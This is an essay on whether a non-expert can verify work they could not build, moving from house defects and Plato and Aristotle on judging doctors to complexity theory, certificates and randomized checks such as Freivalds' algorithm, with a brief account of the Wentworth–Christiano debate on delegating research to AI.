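# Can a Person Verify What They Could Not Build?

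## What does it mean to verify something you could not build?

People who commission a house usually could not have built it, but they still have to decide whether to accept it when it is finished. To decide well, they have to verify the work, which means finding out whether the house has the properties it should have. Patients are in much the same position with surgeons, as are companies with the programmers they hire.

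People have long disagreed about how far such verification is possible. In Plato, Socrates asks whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a fake one. According to the same-competence claim, verifying a thing requires the competence needed to build it, so anyone who cannot build it must take the work on trust. Others reply that people who cannot lay a brick regularly commission sound houses. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because people have different properties of the work in mind.

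A definition from measurement science fits the house fairly well. In the entry *2.44 verification* of its international vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". Verification therefore requires evidence and a specification, a written statement of the properties the work must have. A good specification can greatly reduce what the checker needs to learn. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams under a standard one-kilogram weight. A shopper who doesn't know how to build a scale can put the weight on and read the number. "The house is well built" is a much worse specification, because the client would need to know what to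 look at.

A house can also meet its specification and still be unsuitable for its owner. If the drawings call for one small radiator in the north bedroom and the builder fits exactly that, the work passes even if the bedroom is cold. Chemists and engineers use a separate term, validation, for confirming that the requirements themselves suit the intended use, as IUPAC's entry *validation* in the chemists' standard glossary explains. A client who cannot read a heating plan may have agreed to the mistake in the contract, months before building began.

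### How the owner could find out

A homeowner can see some properties of a house at a glance, such as whether the front door shuts, the taps run and the roof has all its tiles. The owner learns others by living there, such as that one bedroom is cold or that the shower takes four minutes to run warm. To check the wiring, the owner needs an instrument, or somebody who has one, because a socket with a working earth connection looks exactly like a socket without one. The owner learns about other properties only when something fails. A house on too shallow a foundation may stand straight for years, until a dry summer shrinks the clay under it and a wall cracks.

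How hard a property is to check can change over time. While the foundation trench was open, anyone with a tape measure and the right number from the drawings could have checked its depth. Once the concrete was in and the house stood on top, the same check required digging, even though the client knew as much about building as before.

British figures show how long defects in a new home can take to appear. In a survey of more than 36,000 buyers eight weeks after completion, 90% were satisfied with the quality of their home, according to the Home Builders Federation (HBF, 2026), the builders' trade body. Most had still reported some problems to the builder, according to Showhouse (2026), a trade magazine. At eight weeks, buyers are judging doors, finish and perhaps part of one winter. Roofs take longer to judge. Richard Smith of the National House Building Council (NHBC), which sells ten-year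 warranties on new homes, told the House of Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, in *Oral evidence* (2026), that water coming in is the most common claim and that claims commonly appear in years six and seven. Part of that delay comes from the warranty, since the builder is responsible for repairs in the first two years. But Smith also attributed it to materials deteriorating, and a survey at eight weeks could not capture leaks that start years later.

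Lawyers distinguish patent defects, which inspection would reveal, from latent defects, which ordinary inspection of the finished work would not. *D is for Defect*, by the construction lawyers Fenwick Elliott, explains that the test in English law is whether the fault was there to see, whether or not anybody saw it, so a cracked wall or missing roof tiles will usually count as patent. For commercial clients the Court of Appeal went further, ruling that a defect is patent if the client could reasonably have discovered it with the skilled advice that such a client "might be expected to retain" (quoted by Fenwick Elliott). On that view, a fault can be patent even if the client would never have found it alone, because the court treats the skill of those advisers as the client's own.

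California law sets different deadlines for suing over patent and latent construction defects. According to the law firm Tyson Mendes, an owner has four years after substantial completion to sue over a patent defect, and three years from discovery to sue over a latent one, up to ten years after completion.

### The house, the work and the builder

Besides inspecting the house itself, a client can check the building process or the people who did the work. OIML includes all three under conformity assessment, its general term for determining whether something meets its requirements. The client might check the process by asking for dated photographs of the open trench, or of the insulation before the plasterboard covered it, and check the people by asking about their qualifications, insurance and earlier customers.

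These checks catch different things. Nigel Cates, the chief ombudsman for new homes, told the Commons committee that some of the damp houses his office sees were damp from the start because of how builders had stored the materials. A client looking at fresh paint on handover day would have had trouble noticing the damp. Someone walking past the site in the rain months earlier might have seen the timber lying uncovered. Recognising the problem would have required knowing that wet timber matters, but no skill in working with it.

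Evidence about the people who built something is the easiest kind for a layperson to collect and the most indirect. If a builder has twenty happy customers, their houses are probably decent, though some may have faults that haven't appeared yet. The client still has to infer the quality of a new house from those earlier ones.

### Finding one fault and showing that there is none

A client can often reject a house with much less knowledge than they would need to accept it responsibly. One wide crack across the living-room wall is enough reason to refuse the keys, but to accept them responsibly the client needs to know that the foundation is deep enough, which they can't tell from the walls even if every wall is smooth.

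Programmers face the same asymmetry. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be a very effective way to show that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A test covers only the cases somebody tried, so it can miss a fault in any other case. Dijkstra proposed that programmers develop a proof of correctness alongside the program.

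The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists several exceptions to the rule in its title, and they help the layperson. If a program can receive only a limited number of inputs, one can try them all. If one can prove that a whole class of inputs behaves alike, one test per class is enough. A house has a limited number of sockets, so an electrician can test every one and establish that, on that day, none lacks an earth connection. Nobody can test a foundation against every summer of the next sixty years, so the client has to rely on a reason for thinking that the untried cases will go like the tried ones, such as an engineer's calculation from the soil and the load. The essay also warns that a proof establishes that a program conforms to its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong.

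### Three versions of the same-competence claim

People who say that only a builder can check a building may mean one of three things. On the strong version, verification requires all of the builder's competence. On the moderate version, it requires some of it. The client doesn't have to be able to lay bricks, but does have to know, for example, that a wall needs a barrier against rising damp and roughly where it goes. On the weak version, there is no minimum, and more competence only makes the client less likely to accept a bad building.

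One person who can reliably verify something they could not build is enough to refute the strong version. That person would not refute the moderate version, since they may well have learned part of the trade. The weak version is hard to deny but not very useful on its own. We would also need to know how quickly bad acceptances become less frequent as the client learns, and for which properties.

The strong version has a real argument behind it:

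1. To verify a piece of work is to rule out the ways in which it can be wrong.
2. Nobody can rule out a fault without knowing that such a fault is possible.
3. Only someone able to build the thing knows the ways in which it can be wrong.
4. So only someone able to build the thing can verify it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 looks doubtful when many faults share one visible effect. A roofer could name a dozen ways for a roof to leak, but an owner who stays dry through a stormy winter has evidence against all of them without being able to name any. Premise 3 is probably too strong, because a surveyor who has examined a thousand failed roofs may know more about how roofs fail than many people who lay tiles. The argument is strongest for faults like the shallow foundation, which give no common sign until it is too late to act on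 it.

In psychology, Kruger and Dunning (1999) defended a version of premise 3. They argued that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often the same skills needed to evaluate competence in it, so incompetent people fail to notice their own mistakes. Since they say only "often", their claim is closer to the moderate version of the premise than to the strong one. Their participants took a skills test and then rated how they had done. Economics from the Top Down (2022), an economics blog, contends that the famous pattern in the results is a statistical artefact, because the test score appears on both sides of the comparison. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns people rating themselves, whereas a client is rating someone else's work and can check whether the bedroom is warm.

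John Wentworth is the most forceful recent defender of something like the same-competence claim. He writes about delegating research to AI systems but takes his examples from his own home. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he lists his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator, and says that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that had made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He had not noticed them because he did not know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. (Economists use the term "credence goods" for the extreme case, in which buyers cannot judge a product's quality, or whether they needed it, even after using it.) In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, he argues that even a billionaire who wants a cure for cancer cannot simply buy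 one, because the billionaire could not tell which of the thousands of people who claim to know how to find a cure actually does.

One reader replied to Wentworth that a buyer can put in only a little effort and is trying to end up better off, so it does not matter much that a huge investigation would find improvements. This seems right for water bottles, but it is less reassuring for a house's foundation, where a fault the buyer missed may cost more than everything else in the house.

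The AI researcher Jason Wei takes nearly the opposite view. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly check whether it is working properly. The discussion under Wentworth's essay contains an apparent counterexample, in which a customer cannot tell whether a large piece of code from a contractor has security holes. The two cases are compatible and could even involve the same website, because a user can see at a glance whether the photographs load, while a security hole is a latent defect.

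### What a pass is worth

A checker can pass unsound work, which is a false acceptance, or reject sound work, which is a false rejection. OIML calls the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the party who bears the loss. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsound work that a checker passes. A client whose house has passed wants a different number, the chance that the house is unsound despite passing. To calculate that from the false acceptance rate, the client also needs to know how common unsound houses are.

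Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 houses are sound, and that three checkers each pass 95% of the sound ones. The checkers differ only in how many of the 100 unsound houses they pass.

| False acceptance rate | Sound houses passed | Unsound houses passed | Chance that a passed house is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 855 | 50 | 855 / 905, about 94% |
| 10% | 855 | 10 | 855 / 865, about 99% |
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 855 / 950, exactly 90% |

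Before any check, the client could be 90% confident that the house is sound, because most houses are. A pass from the checker who misses half the bad houses raises that to about 94%, and a pass from the one who misses a tenth raises it to about 99%. The client learns nothing from the last checker, although this checker also passes 95% of sound houses and would look just as good as the others to a client who only ever bought sound ones.

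In general, if *s* is the share of houses that are sound, *a* the share of sound houses that the checker passes and *b* the false acceptance rate, the chance that a passed house is sound is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

The client's confidence after a pass depends heavily on *s*. If only half of the houses were sound, a pass from the checker who misses half the bad ones would leave the client about 66% confident that the house is sound, and a pass from the one who misses a tenth about 90%. The false rejection rate matters as well, since a checker could bring *b* down to zero by refusing every house, including the sound ones.

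A checker's *b* also varies with the type of fault. A client who walks carefully through the rooms may catch nine bad doors in ten, but will pass houses on shallow foundations as often as houses on deep ones, because they look the same from inside. For foundations, this client is the checker in the last row of the table, and getting better at spotting bad doors would not help them judge foundations.

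## Must one be a doctor to recognise a doctor?

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, try to define temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance in oneself and in others. Socrates sees the appeal, because people who had this ability could delegate safely. They would never attempt what they did not understand, but would hand it to someone who did, and every house or state they ran would be free of error. He then argues that the ability could not achieve this, because someone who had only that could not tell a doctor from a pretender.

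### How Socrates gets to his conclusion

Socrates starts from the idea that each science has its own subject. Medicine deals with health and disease, and people know about health through medicine, not through temperance. Temperance, as Critias defines it, has only science as its subject. Someone who has it can recognise that another person knows something, but would also need that person's science to say what they know.

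Suppose a temperate person wants to find out whether a man who calls himself a doctor really is one. Socrates rules out asking the man about medicine, on the odd ground that medicine is a science and only temperance is knowledge of sciences, so a doctor knows about health and disease but nothing about medicine. The examiner therefore has to take actual cases of illness and ask whether what the man says about them is true and what he does is right. Critias agrees that nobody could judge either without the medical art, so the examiner would have to be a doctor as well as temperate. Socrates extends this to every other art and concludes that a person can recognise only a "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

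His pretenders include people who sincerely think they know medicine. A client who is good at spotting liars might catch a fraud, but that skill would not help against a quack who believes what he says.

Without Socrates' claim that doctors know nothing of medicine, Critias would have a reasonable answer. A sensible patient asks how the doctor knows that a treatment works and what would change the doctor's mind. Judging the answers takes some sense of what good evidence looks like, but perhaps not much medical knowledge. Socrates can exclude such questions only by dividing knowledge so strictly that the doctor can say nothing about evidence and the examiner can say nothing about health.

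Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, argues that Plato meant his readers to object to this picture of knowledge. In the *Apology*, Plato presents Socrates' awareness of his own ignorance as the basis of an exemplary life, but in the *Charmides* Socrates argues that such self-knowledge is impossible and would be useless even if it were possible. Rasmussen thinks Plato intended this conflict as a challenge to the reader. Other readers may think Plato changed his mind or was trying out an argument. But there is a real puzzle, because in the *Apology* Socrates tests politicians, poets and craftsmen without having their skills.

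Someone who is not a doctor can test a person who claims to be one by looking for contradictions. If two of the person's answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, and an examiner can often see this without knowing which answer is right. This can expose some pretenders, but it is not enough to certify a doctor, since a quack with a consistent theory of disease would pass.

### Counting recoveries

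Socrates considers the doctor's words and actions, but never suggests checking whether the patients recovered. Critias could have replied that anyone can count how many of a doctor's patients die.

Socrates could reasonably have replied that many patients recover whatever anyone does to them, and good doctors lose patients, so a recovery does not show that the treatment was right. Recoveries are still evidence, and the evidence is stronger when there are more cases. Suppose that 80% of a real doctor's patients recover and that 60% of a pretender's do, mostly because they would have recovered anyway. If a city trusts anybody with at least eight recoveries among ten patients, it passes about 68% of real doctors, but also about 17% of pretenders. If it instead requires at least seventy recoveries among a hundred patients, it passes more than 99% of real doctors and only about 2.5% of pretenders.

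The people applying this rule have to recognise a recovered patient and keep honest records. They also need to make sure that the practices are comparable, because a pretender who turns away everyone seriously ill could look excellent. None of this requires the ability to cure anyone, although working out which patients were seriously ill might take some medicine. (Track records are also among the kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses in his modern treatment of how novices choose between experts.)

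A single patient has much less evidence than the city. If the patient initially thinks the man is equally likely to be a doctor or a pretender, one recovery should raise their confidence that he is a doctor to only about 57%.

One way to defend Socrates is to narrow his claim. In a footnote to her commentary on the dialogue, on a page reissued as *Errata*, Voula Tsouna says that he means the ability to tell experts from charlatans in an expert, scientific manner, not the ordinary, haphazard ways people do it. On this reading, someone who judges doctors by counting their patients' funerals is no counterexample. The conclusion becomes easier to believe but matters less to a client, who doesn't need to judge doctors as a doctor would and would be content with a method that accepts few charlatans. The narrow reading does suit Socrates' purpose in the dialogue, because he was promised a life without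 error, and a city that trusts one pretender in forty still makes errors.

Plato has Socrates suggest to Critias that the general science might still have a lesser benefit: people who have it might examine others more reliably on subjects they have also learnt themselves. This seems plausible, since a doctor who thinks clearly about evidence will probably be better at assessing colleagues than one who doesn't. But it doesn't help a patient who has learnt no medicine.

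### Aristotle's objection, and who counts as a physician

Aristotle uses the same example to discuss democracy in Book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*. Solon, who reformed the Athenian constitution in the early sixth century BC, let ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account, but not hold office individually. These powers resemble a client's decisions about whom to hire and whether to accept the work. Lockwood argues in *In Praise of Solon* that Aristotle regarded this arrangement as a pre-eminent solution to the problem of how the people should take part in government.

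Aristotle first gives the case against letting laypeople judge experts. On this argument, only someone who could have healed a patient can judge whether a doctor did it properly, so physicians should answer to physicians, and people in general to their peers. The same goes for elections, since people who know geometry will choose a geometrician rightly, as people who know how to steer will a pilot. Even if laypeople have some ability to choose in certain arts, they cannot choose better than experts.

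This sounds like Socrates' conclusion, but Aristotle counts three kinds of physician. Besides the ordinary practitioner and the physician of a higher class, there is the intelligent person who has studied the art, and he says that we credit such people with the power of judging as much as the professionals. So the objection, as he states it, doesn't require the judge to be able to heal anyone. It requires a medical education. (Sociologists now use the term "interactional expertise" for a related ability, fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work.)

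The *Charmides* leaves room for such a person too. An examiner who puts ten cases to a supposed doctor needs to know the right answers to those ten, but may not be able to treat the next patient. Socrates moves from saying that the examiner needs some medical knowledge to saying that the examiner must be a doctor, and Critias does not object.

### Many judges

Aristotle's first reply is that people who are individually worse judges than the experts may judge as well or better as a group. Earlier in the chapter he explains how this could happen with music and poetry, where different people understand different parts of a work and together understand the whole.

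Several visitors to a house could find faults that one alone would miss. One notices a smell of damp, and another has hung enough doors to see that the frame is crooked. Suppose that each of ten visitors independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault. One visitor alone would miss it 80% of the time, but the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. More visitors also raise more false alarms. If each independently has a 3% chance of complaining about something that is fine in a sound house, at least one of the ten will do so in about 26% of sound houses.

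Pooling also does nothing about faults like the shallow foundation, which none of the visitors could detect.

Aristotle does not think pooling works for every crowd. He remarks that if it did, the argument would apply equally to animals. In *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, an analysis of the first half of the chapter, Hatzistavrou (2021) takes the crowd there to be a body of citizen-soldiers. On his reading, they understand politics less well than the best citizens but do better because they have more experience between them, and they combine their separate judgements without having to argue their way to shared reasons. If he is right, Aristotle gives a crowd credit only when it has relevant experience.

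This causes some trouble for the reply about physicians, which comes in the second half of the chapter and relies on the first. Hatzistavrou notes that by then Aristotle is talking about a multitude made up mainly of the poor. Aristotle compares their judgement to impure food, which can make a wholesome meal when mixed with pure food. If a crowd's judgement has to be mixed with that of better citizens, it is hard to see how the crowd could be the better judge by itself. The comparison seems to support the more modest claim that the crowd can add to the judgement of better citizens, as a homeowner walking round the house with a surveyor can point out what the surveyor has missed.

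Aristotle also argues that the poor should have a role because a state that excludes them will be full of enemies. That would be a reason to let citizens audit their officials even if they did it badly. Solon's constitution is therefore weaker evidence about what laypeople can verify than it might appear.

### The house, the rudder and the feast

The second reply applies even to a single judge. Aristotle says that in some arts, people who lack the art can still judge its products, and the maker may not be the best judge. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

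Of these three judges, the guest needs no training, the householder needs to have lived in the house for a while, and the pilot has a difficult skill of his own, other than carpentry. A passenger on the same ship, without that skill, might have no idea whether the rudder was any good.

Aristotle is surely right about the properties he seems to have in mind, because the person judging them has evidence that the maker lacks. The owner of a house knows that the north bedroom is cold from sleeping there, which the builder has never done. A guest knows whether dinner was enjoyable, whatever the cook thinks of the sauce.

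But a house also has to stay up. Suppose a roof beam is too thin to survive a heavy snowfall, which has a 5% chance of happening in any given winter. The beam has about a 60% chance of lasting ten winters. If one house in ten has a beam like this, and sound beams never break, an owner whose roof has held for ten years should be about 94% confident that the beam is sound, up from 90% on the day of moving in. The owner has learned very little about the beam by living in the house, though a lot about the bedroom. Similarly, shellfish that tastes fine to a guest at a feast may still be unsafe to eat.

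Medicine is missing from Aristotle's list, although the objection he is answering was about physicians. A patient is in some sense the user of medicine and usually knows better than the doctor whether the pain has gone, but may not know whether it would have gone anyway or whether the drug will do harm in five years. Aristotle claims only that *some* arts produce things that outsiders can judge. To defend the citizens' audit on this ground, he would also need to show that governing is more like building a house than treating a disease. It is probably like both, since citizens can tell that bread is expensive without knowing whether the treasurer caused it.

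### When Plato puts the user first

Plato had already ranked the user above the maker in Book X of the *Republic*, which is surprising after the *Charmides*. Socrates distinguishes the arts of using, making and imitating a thing. A painter can paint a bridle, and the leather-worker and the smith can make one, but only the horseman knows what it ought to be like. Likewise, the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes perform well and what to make, and the maker complies. Socrates says the user has knowledge, while the maker has only correct belief, which comes from listening to someone who knows.

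The *Cratylus* gives the same ranking. The weaver is the one who knows whether a carpenter has made a shuttle properly, and the lyre-player judges the lyre. Aristotle's example of the rudder also appears there, and the carpenter must make it under the pilot's direction if it is to be good.

Socrates' reason in the *Republic* is that the goodness of a tool depends on what it was made for. If so, the person who uses it is well placed to judge what it should do and whether it does it. A horseman can specify what he needs from a bit and check much of that by riding. But he may know little about iron, so if the smith has used brittle metal, the horseman may find out only when the bit snaps at a gallop.

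These passages can be reconciled with the *Charmides* because the two dialogues describe different tests. In the *Charmides*, Socrates examines a person by asking whether what he says about his subject is true, while in the *Republic* the flute-player judges a product by playing it. A flute-player might be unable to tell from conversation whether a stranger knows how to season wood, yet know within a minute that the stranger's flute is out of tune. Both dialogues also require the judge to have an art, which is the doctor's own art in the *Charmides* and riding or playing in the *Republic*. Neither explains how someone without these arts could judge.

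In Book I of the *Politics* (in a 1999 edition of Benjamin Jowett's translation), Aristotle discusses households that own slaves and asks much less of the person in charge. The master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to carry out, and Aristotle sees nothing great or wonderful in this knowledge. That may be true of giving orders, since it takes less knowledge to ask for a new roof than to build one, but the master still has to find out whether the roof is sound. Aristotle adds that masters who can afford it leave the household to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. They then have to judge the steward, and so face the same difficulty that Socrates raised about the doctor.

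### Which versions of the claim survive

Socrates' conclusion in the *Charmides* is the strong version of the same-competence claim, applied to every art. The flute-player and the guest refute it as a general rule. Aristotle's educated person, who judges treatment without practising medicine, would also refute it for medicine if such people judge reliably. Aristotle reports that we credit them with this ability but does not show that they have it.

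The moderate version, that a judge needs some of the maker's competence, is close to the objection Aristotle sets out to answer. It fails for the taste of the feast, which a guest who has never cooked can judge perfectly well. It is much more plausible for the beam, because an owner who knows nothing about timber and loads can look at it every day for ten years and learn almost nothing about whether it will hold.

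Even the weak version, that a more competent person is less likely to accept bad work, has exceptions for individual properties. Learning bricklaying would not make the owner any better at noticing that the bedroom is cold. It might help them guess why, or suspect in August that the bedroom will be cold in January, which would be useful if they had to accept the house in August.

Neither philosopher explains how the householder should check the beam. Finding out by living in the house takes too long, and asking the neighbours helps only if one of them knows about beams. The householder could send for an expert, but would have to recognise one, and Critias never found out how to do that.

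## Is checking easier than making?

Many people who say that checking is easier than making are thinking of an idea from computer science. Computer scientists compare the number of steps a computer needs to find an answer with the number it needs to confirm one.

Suppose a host wants to seat sixty wedding guests at three large tables so that no two guests who dislike each other share a table. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to assign the guests, and a computer trying a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to get through them all. A host who is given a finished plan only has to compare it with the list of pairs who dislike each other. Sixty guests make at most 1,770 pairs, so this takes an afternoon at worst, and the host doesn't need to know how anyone found the plan.

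(Better methods than trying every plan would deal with sixty guests quickly. But nobody has found a method that stays fast on every guest list as the lists get longer.)

### P and NP

Complexity theorists study how much computing different problems require, and they sort yes-or-no questions into classes. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra evidence, supplied by whoever found the answer, that lets a computer check it within the same kind of limit. "Is there a seating plan that works?" belongs to NP, and a working plan is the certificate.

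Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can answer a question quickly doesn't need a certificate. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that for some questions a "yes" is easy to confirm but no fast method can find the answer. Factoring seems to be hard in this way. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Confirming the right answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

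Beliefs about what computers cannot do quickly are sometimes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve one particular problem. The hypothesis is stronger than the belief that P and NP differ, so they may still differ even if the disproof is correct.

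Even if P and NP differ, it doesn't follow that checking is easier than making in general, because NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The conjecture implies that some of these problems are hard to solve, but it has no bearing on whether a roof beam is easy to check.

Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. If no seating plan works, the host may have no quick way to confirm it. Sometimes it is easy to see, as when four guests all dislike one another and there are only three tables. But many guest lists are impossible for subtler reasons, and no one knows of a type of short certificate that would cover them all. House buyers have the same trouble confirming that a house has no faults.

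In everyday work, checking something can be easier or harder than making it. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### A program that stops

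In 2022 John Wentworth gave an example in which making is trivial but checking is, in general, impossible. A program halts if it eventually stops running. A beginner can write one that halts, such as a program that only prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. One program that is hard to check goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

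Several readers objected that the example compares tasks of different sizes. The programmer can choose one easy program, while the checker has to deal with any program someone might send. Checking the "hello" program is no harder than writing it, and if the programmer had to list all the programs that halt, his task would be impossible too. They are right, but clients are often in the checker's position. A builder can stick to methods he understands, while whoever inspects the house has to deal with whatever methods he used.

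Another reader defended the slogan by arguing that checking need never be harder than making if the checker may choose what counts as evidence, because the checker can ignore the evidence and repeat the builder's search. That is also true, but it won't help most clients, because they lack the competence to repeat the builder's work.

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave the most substantial reply. He and Wentworth cared about the question because of a dispute over delegating research to AI, but most of what they said applies to any client.

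Christiano argued that a client can refuse unclear work. Suppose the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a twelve-inch pile without measuring it carefully. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, however, the client would need a very precise instrument and an exact definition of "tall" to check it. But the client can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

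Websites already do something like this. Most don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format that makes harmful code much easier to keep out, though this means refusing some harmless HTML too. A homeowner who accepted only conventional roofs would also turn away some good unusual ones, and might think this worth it.

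Refusing unclear work protects the client only if bad work looks unclear. A tidy house on a shallow foundation looks fine, so the client would have no reason to send it back.

### Once somebody points out the flaw

Christiano's second reply deals with some of these cases. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but a claim to have found one is usually easy to check. A critic can demonstrate the hole by breaking in, even if the client cannot follow the critic's reasoning. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. He asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise even after an explanation.

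Wentworth answered that we would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. He considers juries very unreliable, and suggested this shows that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has found a real hole in the other's case. (Another reader doubted this, since juries can go wrong for other reasons.) Christiano replied that one can look for less extreme examples, such as flaws that take ten hours to recognise, or that only an expert can recognise. His argument seems stronger to me, because difficulty comes in degrees and we should be able to see the milder cases.

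Wentworth made a stronger point about adversaries. He said reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that safe delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. But someone who wants to deceive the checker can hide a problem where the checker is least likely to look.

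The effect on a client can be large. Of the thousand houses from earlier, 900 were sound. Suppose a critic finds a fault in 80% of the unsound ones, and the client can confirm every real fault and dismiss every imaginary one. Then all 900 sound houses pass, along with 20 unsound ones, so a house that passes has about a 98% chance of being sound. If the builders learn what the critic looks for and put their faults elsewhere, so that the critic catches only 5% of the unsound houses, 95 of them pass. The chance then falls to about 90%, roughly what it was before anybody looked, even though the client is just as good at confirming faults.

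A reader of the exchange made a related complaint. If an adviser keeps pointing out faults and the client keeps fixing them until the adviser has nothing more to say, the client will want to know whether the work is now sound. The client needs little competence to confirm the faults the adviser found, but can learn something from the adviser's silence only with reason to believe that the adviser would have found any that remained.

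### When the answer comes with evidence

Another reader offered a tidier example than the halting program. A semiprime is the product of two primes, like 221, which is 13 × 17. Anyone can make a large semiprime by multiplying two large primes. But no known method of checking whether someone else's large number is a semiprime is in general much faster than factoring it, which can take a research project. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) reported that one 240-digit semiprime had been factored, and noted a journalist's observation that better algorithms had contributed more to the speed-up than faster computers.

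The maker can remove the difficulty by handing over the two primes as a certificate. The checker multiplies them and runs a quick test to confirm that each is prime. Neither step requires the ability to factor large numbers. A maker who wants to keep the primes secret, perhaps because they protect somebody's messages, can instead use a certificate that proves the number is a semiprime without revealing its factors.

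Making a large prime is harder than checking one because making it takes many checks. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Big Prime Number* describes the simplest method, which is to pick a random 1,000-digit number, test it, and try another if it isn't prime. Around one in 2,300 numbers of that length is prime, so the search takes about 2,300 tests on average.

Certificates can sometimes establish that something does not exist. Cook mentions certificates that a solution is the best possible, and others that a problem has no solution. Suppose a joiner has forty hours to spend on doors, which take two hours and earn £60 each, and windows, which take one hour and earn £25. He plans to make twenty doors and earn £1,200. To show that no other mix earns more, he can point out that doors earn £30 an hour and windows £25, so forty hours can't earn more than £1,200. His business partner can check that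 in a few seconds, without trying every other mix.

### Checking by tossing coins

A checker can sometimes save a lot of work by choosing at random what to test, even if the builder supplies only the finished answer. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a well-known example in the 1970s.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*, combines each row of *A* with each column of *B* by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results. If both matrices have a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the product has a million entries. Each entry takes a thousand multiplications, so the full product takes a billion.

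Suppose someone claims that the product is *C*. Freivalds' check goes as follows:

1. Toss a coin a thousand times and write down the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the list that comes out.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. If the two final lists differ anywhere, reject *C*.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, and each round does this three times, so twenty rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of the billion.

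A smaller case shows how the check catches an error. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the builder gives 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely results for two coin tosses:

| *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | *C* times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
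| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The error is in the second column, so the check catches it whenever the second toss gives a one. Several errors can cancel each other out for some lists. But once every coin has landed except the one for a wrong entry's column, the two possible results of that last toss give different discrepancies in the entry's row, so at most one of them can be zero. Each round therefore catches a wrong product at least half the time. The chance of missing it in all twenty rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

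This holds no matter how the builder chose the wrong product, as long as they chose it before the checker flipped the coins. If the checker always used the list (1, 0), a builder who knew this could put all the errors in the second column and pass every time.

Freivalds' check takes less work than multiplying the matrices *A* and *B*, but it requires nearly as much knowledge. Multiplying *A* by *B* means multiplying *A* by each column of *B* in turn, so anyone who can carry out the check could also work out the product, given enough time.

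### Two balls that look the same

In another standard example, the checker lacks the relevant ability altogether. A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says one is red and the other green. The man takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows the balls again and asks his friend whether he swapped them.

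If the friend can see a difference, she will always be right. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and will be right half the time. She would get ten answers right by luck only once in 1,024 attempts, and twenty about once in a million. So the man can become very confident that the balls differ, although he can't see any difference and hasn't learned which ball is red.

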